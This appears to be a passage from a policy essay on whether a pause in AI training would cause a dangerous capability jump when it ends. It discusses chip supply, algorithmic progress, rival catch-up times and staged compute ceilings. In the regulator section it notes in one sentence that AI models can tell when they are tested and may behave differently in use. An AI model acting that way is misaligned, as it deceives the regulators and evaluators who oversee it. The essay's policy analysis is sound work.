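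Even a good limit needs a regulator with the power and the will to enforce it. NIH could withhold grants, and Japan's new nuclear regulator could keep idle reactors shut. The Japanese regulator has been less firm with reactors that are already running. In August 2026 it extended the deadlines for their anti-terror facilities, which prevented a shutdown, as Ziegler reports in *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken* (2026).

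## Which features would carry over to an AI pause

Some obstacles that slowed the return of earlier technologies would also slow AI developers after a pause, but others, such as long construction times, hardly apply to software.

### Who would keep buying chips

Heninger expected a restraint to hurt an input more when the restrained technology uses a large share of it. AI's share differs by component. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins this memory to a processor. By its estimate, they used only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating.

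AI's share of the logic dies is rising fast. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of them, used to sell its 3-nanometre output mostly to makers of phones and PCs. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, expected AI to take just under 60 percent of that output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Epoch AI's figure of 12 percent also covers the older 5-nanometre generation, so the share did not jump fivefold in a year. Zheng (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

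Critics of a pause can argue that people would keep using existing AI during it, and that chipmakers cannot meet even that demand. This is a better argument than one they could make in 2023, that gamers and phone makers would pay for better chips whatever happened to AI, which is much weaker now. Anthropic added $6 billion in annualised revenue in February 2026 alone, and Chiam and colleagues think it would have added more with more computing power. They expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years, because it has to put up new buildings before it can install machines. Zheng reports that TSMC now has nearly 20 factories under construction. If developers stopped ordering chips for training, other customers in the queue would probably take them.

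However, TSMC has been cautious. Its investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. A company that expands so slowly in a boom might cut back quickly if its largest customers could no longer train bigger models.

Even then, a lot of hardware would build up. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If that continued through a three-year pause, the total in use would grow about 16-fold. Suppose instead that sales stopped growing on the first day. At past growth rates, all the AI chips sold until then would equal about 1.09 years of current sales, so after three more years the total would have grown by a factor of

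(1.09 + 3) ÷ 1.09 ≈ 3.8

If sales fell by half, the total would still more than double.

### Whether methods would keep improving

Progress in methods might stall more easily than progress in chips, because researchers may need large training runs to find better methods and to benefit from them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by removing known improvements from small language models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, these and other improvements from the literature explain less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at small scale, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold. Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs grow: the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model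 size and data.

A hundredfold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, or 3.5-fold over a three-year pause. The earlier example of a 52-fold backlog assumed a software gain of about 23-fold. With a 3.5-fold gain, the backlog would be about 8-fold.

But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so applying the conclusions to frontier systems requires a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain came from better training data, which the experiments did not test. Companies could keep improving their data during a pause. Epoch AI also noticed that models recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little. This is some of the best evidence for the critics, because it resembles what would happen under a ceiling.

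Companies would also have a strong incentive to make existing models cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices of open models to estimate that this efficiency improves about threefold a year, excluding gains from cheaper hardware. A cheaper model is not necessarily more capable, but a developer can run more copies of it at once.

Methods would probably keep improving, though more slowly. Many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at scale. A ceiling at the current frontier would still permit very large tests, so it would mainly hold back methods that become useful only above that ceiling.

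### Chinese developers under chip controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers have had to improve their models with less compute than their rivals. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan blamed this shortage on both the export controls and a lack of money.

Chinese models have kept up fairly well. Since 2023 they have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, and never by more than 14, according to Epoch AI. US government testers think the gap is widening, but independent measurements suggest it has stayed roughly constant, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The technology executive Alvin Graylin told the German broadcaster DW that the controls had forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient".

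This is evidence that methods improve even when chips are scarce. But Chinese developers could rent computing power abroad and train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. Both became harder in November 2026. New US rules on overseas data centres and tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic are delaying models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5 (The News International, *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts*, 2026). Moonshot, another Chinese developer, usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind (Ahmed, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026), but that lag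 would still be within the range of the past three years.

In a worldwide pause, nobody would be ahead for others to copy. The Chinese record therefore probably overstates how fast methods would improve.

### Copying a model and building a reactor

Reactors take years to build, but a developer that has trained a model can copy it to every suitable computer it owns. A reader of AI Impacts' blog estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight. By that estimate, the chips that trained the model could run about 1,250 copies as soon as training ended.

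The steps before that take longer. A large training run takes months, and Epoch AI estimates that a finished chip ships about 16 weeks after its logic die leaves the factory. But after a pause, developers could move computers from serving customers to training instead of waiting for new ones.

Restricting only the release of new models would make the overhang worse. If companies could train models but not sell them, they would build up finished systems as well as the means to make more, and could release all those systems on the day the restriction ended. Aircraft makers can also develop a new model before regulators let anyone sell it, but they then have to build each plane.

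Slow construction gave people years of warning with reactors and would do so with supersonic airliners, but with AI the warning might last only as long as a training run. Of all the differences between AI and the earlier technologies, this one gives the critics the most support.

### Safety research on the models that exist

Like gene therapy researchers during the halts, AI safety researchers could keep studying existing technology during a pause. They could work out how current models reach their answers and test ways of monitoring them.

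The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, considered how to use a pause in a 2026 essay on restraining AI. He expects the first few years to be the most valuable, because researchers would solve the easier problems first. Human researchers are scarce and slow, so he would have AI systems do much of the work. The pause would therefore have to leave researchers enough compute and access to capable models.

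Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who favour an international ban, doubt that humans can solve the problem at their current level of intelligence, and would use the time to make people more intelligent first. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the technique and the enhanced people would then have to do the research. Simulating a human brain on a computer might be quicker with AI's help, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

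During a pause, researchers could not study faults that appear only in more capable systems. They might ask for permission to train a few such systems under tight security, but that would raise the same problem as gain-of-function research. AI Impacts' Stein-Perlman argues that research time is more valuable when dangerous systems are close, because researchers then have better models to work with and a clearer idea of the threat. An early pause would therefore give them time, but perhaps before they could make the best use of it.

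### A rival with a tenth of the compute

When Europe restricted gene-edited crops, American companies kept developing them, and this did not make Europeans less safe. A rival that ignored an AI pause could be much more dangerous, and it might not need many chips.

Carlsmith starts from an estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. If the leader pauses and a rival has a tenth of its compute, the rival needs enough halvings to make up a factor of ten:

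8 months × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

It draws level in a little over two years. With a hundredth of the compute, it needs about four and a half.

These times depend heavily on the rate of progress. The table covers the range in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the eight-month figure, and adds two newer estimates.

| Compute needed for a given result | Rival with a tenth of the compute | Rival with a hundredth |
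|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| Halves every 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Halves every 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| Falls tenfold a year (Epoch AI) | 1 year | 2 years |
| Falls sixtyfold a year (MIRI) | 7 months | 13 months |

MIRI's figure measures how quickly others can repeat earlier work, which is what a rival does until it catches up with the leader. The rival would probably slow down after that, because it could no longer learn from the leader's models. One commenter on MIRI's estimate thought sixtyfold was too high and threefold too low. A rival could also start from a published model. By Epoch AI's measure, the best downloadable models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

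Carlsmith doubts that the arithmetic would hold in practice. Progress in methods would probably slow during a pause, because fewer people would work on AI and they would have less compute for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. He names this as one of his biggest uncertainties. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they cannot easily find a team working on better methods, and the surveillance needed to be sure there were none would itself be frightening. He still thinks a large group of countries could enforce limits on compute well enough for at least a few years, though he is much less hopeful about decades.

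Rivals also have some reason to hold back. In Carlsmith's illustration, a country expects a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if its rival does. If the rival is racing, the country will want to race too. But if both held back, the risk would fall to 10 percent, and a country that then broke away would raise the risk of its own destruction by 40 percentage points. Two governments that believed these numbers could keep a pause going without much trust, but one of them may not believe the numbers.

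### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, whereas reactors do not help engineers design better reactors. Growth after a pause could therefore be faster than in any of the earlier cases.

In the usual model, as Epoch AI explains it, software becomes 2^r times as efficient each time researchers double the total amount of research done so far, where *r* is the return on research. Once AI systems do the research, more efficient software means more researchers. If *r* is 2, each doubling of the total takes half as long as the one before, and progress keeps speeding up. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long, and progress slows down.

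Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's essay argues that these estimates understate *r* by assuming slower software progress than has occurred, and overstate it by crediting researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. The essay leans against a runaway but puts the chance that automated research would improve software 100,000-fold in a year at about 15 percent.

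A ceiling on training would limit how capable AI systems become at research, but they could still work on better methods during the pause. The backlog of methods might then exceed any estimate based on the years when people did the research. The loss of skills would also matter less than it did for reactors, because a company can store its models and code indefinitely.

This would also speed up progress without a pause, probably by more, because AI researchers would keep getting better. The relevant comparison is between the jump after a pause and the acceleration it replaced, and it is unclear from the model which would be faster.

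### A regulator for releases

No American agency has anything like the power over AI training that NIH has over recombinant DNA research.

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

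The government acted much faster than the FAA or the European Union ever did, but it restricted the release of models, not their development. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for 19 days, while the company could keep training their successors. If such a restriction lasted for years, companies would accumulate finished systems that they could not release. The government also used a power designed for exports, and Congress has not set out when the government may use that power on AI models or what a company must do to make a model available again.

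A regulator would also lack a measurement for AI as reliable as the air pressure under a supersonic aircraft, because AI models can often tell when someone is testing them and may behave differently in use.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about regulation within one country. A company could submit its evidence of safety to an independent agency before each new step, much as aircraft makers do with the FAA. This is harder between rival countries, because the evidence would include the leader's most valuable methods and an inspector might pass them on. Sharing all methods would solve this, but the leading country would have to give up its lead. An international pause may therefore be easier to start than to end safely, because both sides would have to trust whoever approves the next system.

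### Limiting chips as well as training

Governments could reduce the backlog by restraining chip production too. The 52-fold example was for a developer with an unchanged budget. The backlog would be larger if developers could also use the data centres that companies had built for customers during the pause. The table combines a 23-fold software gain over three years with different rates of chip sales, on the assumption that developers use the same share of all AI computing power for training as before.

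| Sales of AI chips during the pause | Growth in total computing power | Backlog after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 16× | 350× |
| Stay level | 3.8× | 85× |
| Fall by half | 2.4× | 54× |
| Stop | None | 23× |

A complete stop would remove more than nine-tenths of the backlog compared with continued growth, but even then the better methods would remain.

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging look like the best places to apply such a limit. AI chips use nearly all of the supply, so the limit would do little harm to the production of phones and ordinary computers. It might even help, because, according to Chiam and colleagues, high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory. A limit on logic dies would do much more damage to other industries.

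Under chip limits, people who use existing AI would have to share a fixed supply of chips, and prices would probably rise. Investors in new chip factories would lose money and would lobby to end the pause. So although chip limits make a sudden end to the pause less harmful, they may also make it more likely.

### Raising the ceiling in stages

The jump also shrinks if governments lift the ceiling gradually. Stein-Perlman recommends either a gradually rising ceiling or safety checks on large training runs, so that the rules do not just expire. Carlsmith also wants restraint to continue at each new level of capability, because he doubts that researchers will solve the problem once and for all during a single pause.

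The ceiling has to rise faster than developers' means, or the backlog never clears. In the 52-fold example, the effective compute that a fixed budget can buy grows about 3.7 times a year. If the ceiling rises by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years

backlog = 52 × (3.7 ÷ g)^t

If the ceiling rises tenfold a year, the backlog clears in about four years. If it rises fourfold a year, the backlog is still 38-fold after four years and takes about half a century to clear. Even tenfold a year is slower than recent progress. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, which, with the same software gain, amounts to about 14-fold a year in effective compute.

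The result is sensitive to the inputs. If the pause halves the rate at which chips and methods improve, the backlog is only about sevenfold, and a ceiling that rises fourfold a year clears it in less than three years. With Epoch AI's newer estimates, a fixed budget buys about 15 times as much effective compute each year as the year before, so even a ceiling that rises tenfold a year falls further behind. Growing budgets would have a similar effect.

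Regulators would also have trouble setting the ceiling, because they can count the operations in a training run but can't measure its effective compute. If they fix the number of operations, developers can use every better method immediately. Capability then rises during the pause, and the overhang that builds up is mainly hardware. To hold effective compute constant, regulators would have to lower the ceiling by about 65 percent every year, on the older software estimate. Carlsmith also suggests that compute limits could tighten over time to allow for better methods.

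To let effective compute grow tenfold a year, regulators would raise the limit on operations about 3.5-fold a year, assuming software improves nearly threefold. But if software is really improving tenfold a year, the same increase would let effective compute grow 35-fold. A fixed timetable therefore seems unwise. Regulators could instead raise the limit one step at a time and test the new systems before allowing the next step, much as NIH loosened its recombinant DNA guidelines when the evidence changed.

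### The best case on each side

Critics of a pause can argue that history is reassuring only because the earlier technologies were slow to build. An AI developer could return with hundreds of times its old effective compute, train a much more capable system within months and copy it immediately. AI researchers might also have added to the backlog of unused advances during the pause. A rival about to catch up could force the leader to resume in a hurry, which is the worst way for a pause to end. Governments could avoid some of this by limiting chips and easing the restrictions in stages, but critics can reasonably doubt that they would do both well.

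Supporters can accept most of this and still prefer a pause, because delay has value of its own. Carlsmith estimates that people have about a 0.75 percent chance of dying each year, and civilisation about a 0.1 percent annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve that for some years. Even the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counted only the interests of people alive today and assumed a higher death rate, found that a delay of up to a few years could be worth it.

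To justify a three-year pause, research during it would have to lower the risk by 0.3 to 3 percentage points, plus whatever the overhang adds through a jump at the end. Research that removed five points would justify the pause if the jump added one point, but if the jump added ten, the pause would do more harm than good. Nobody has a good estimate of how much risk the research would remove or the jump would add, but governments can influence the risk from the jump through how they treat chips and how they end the pause.
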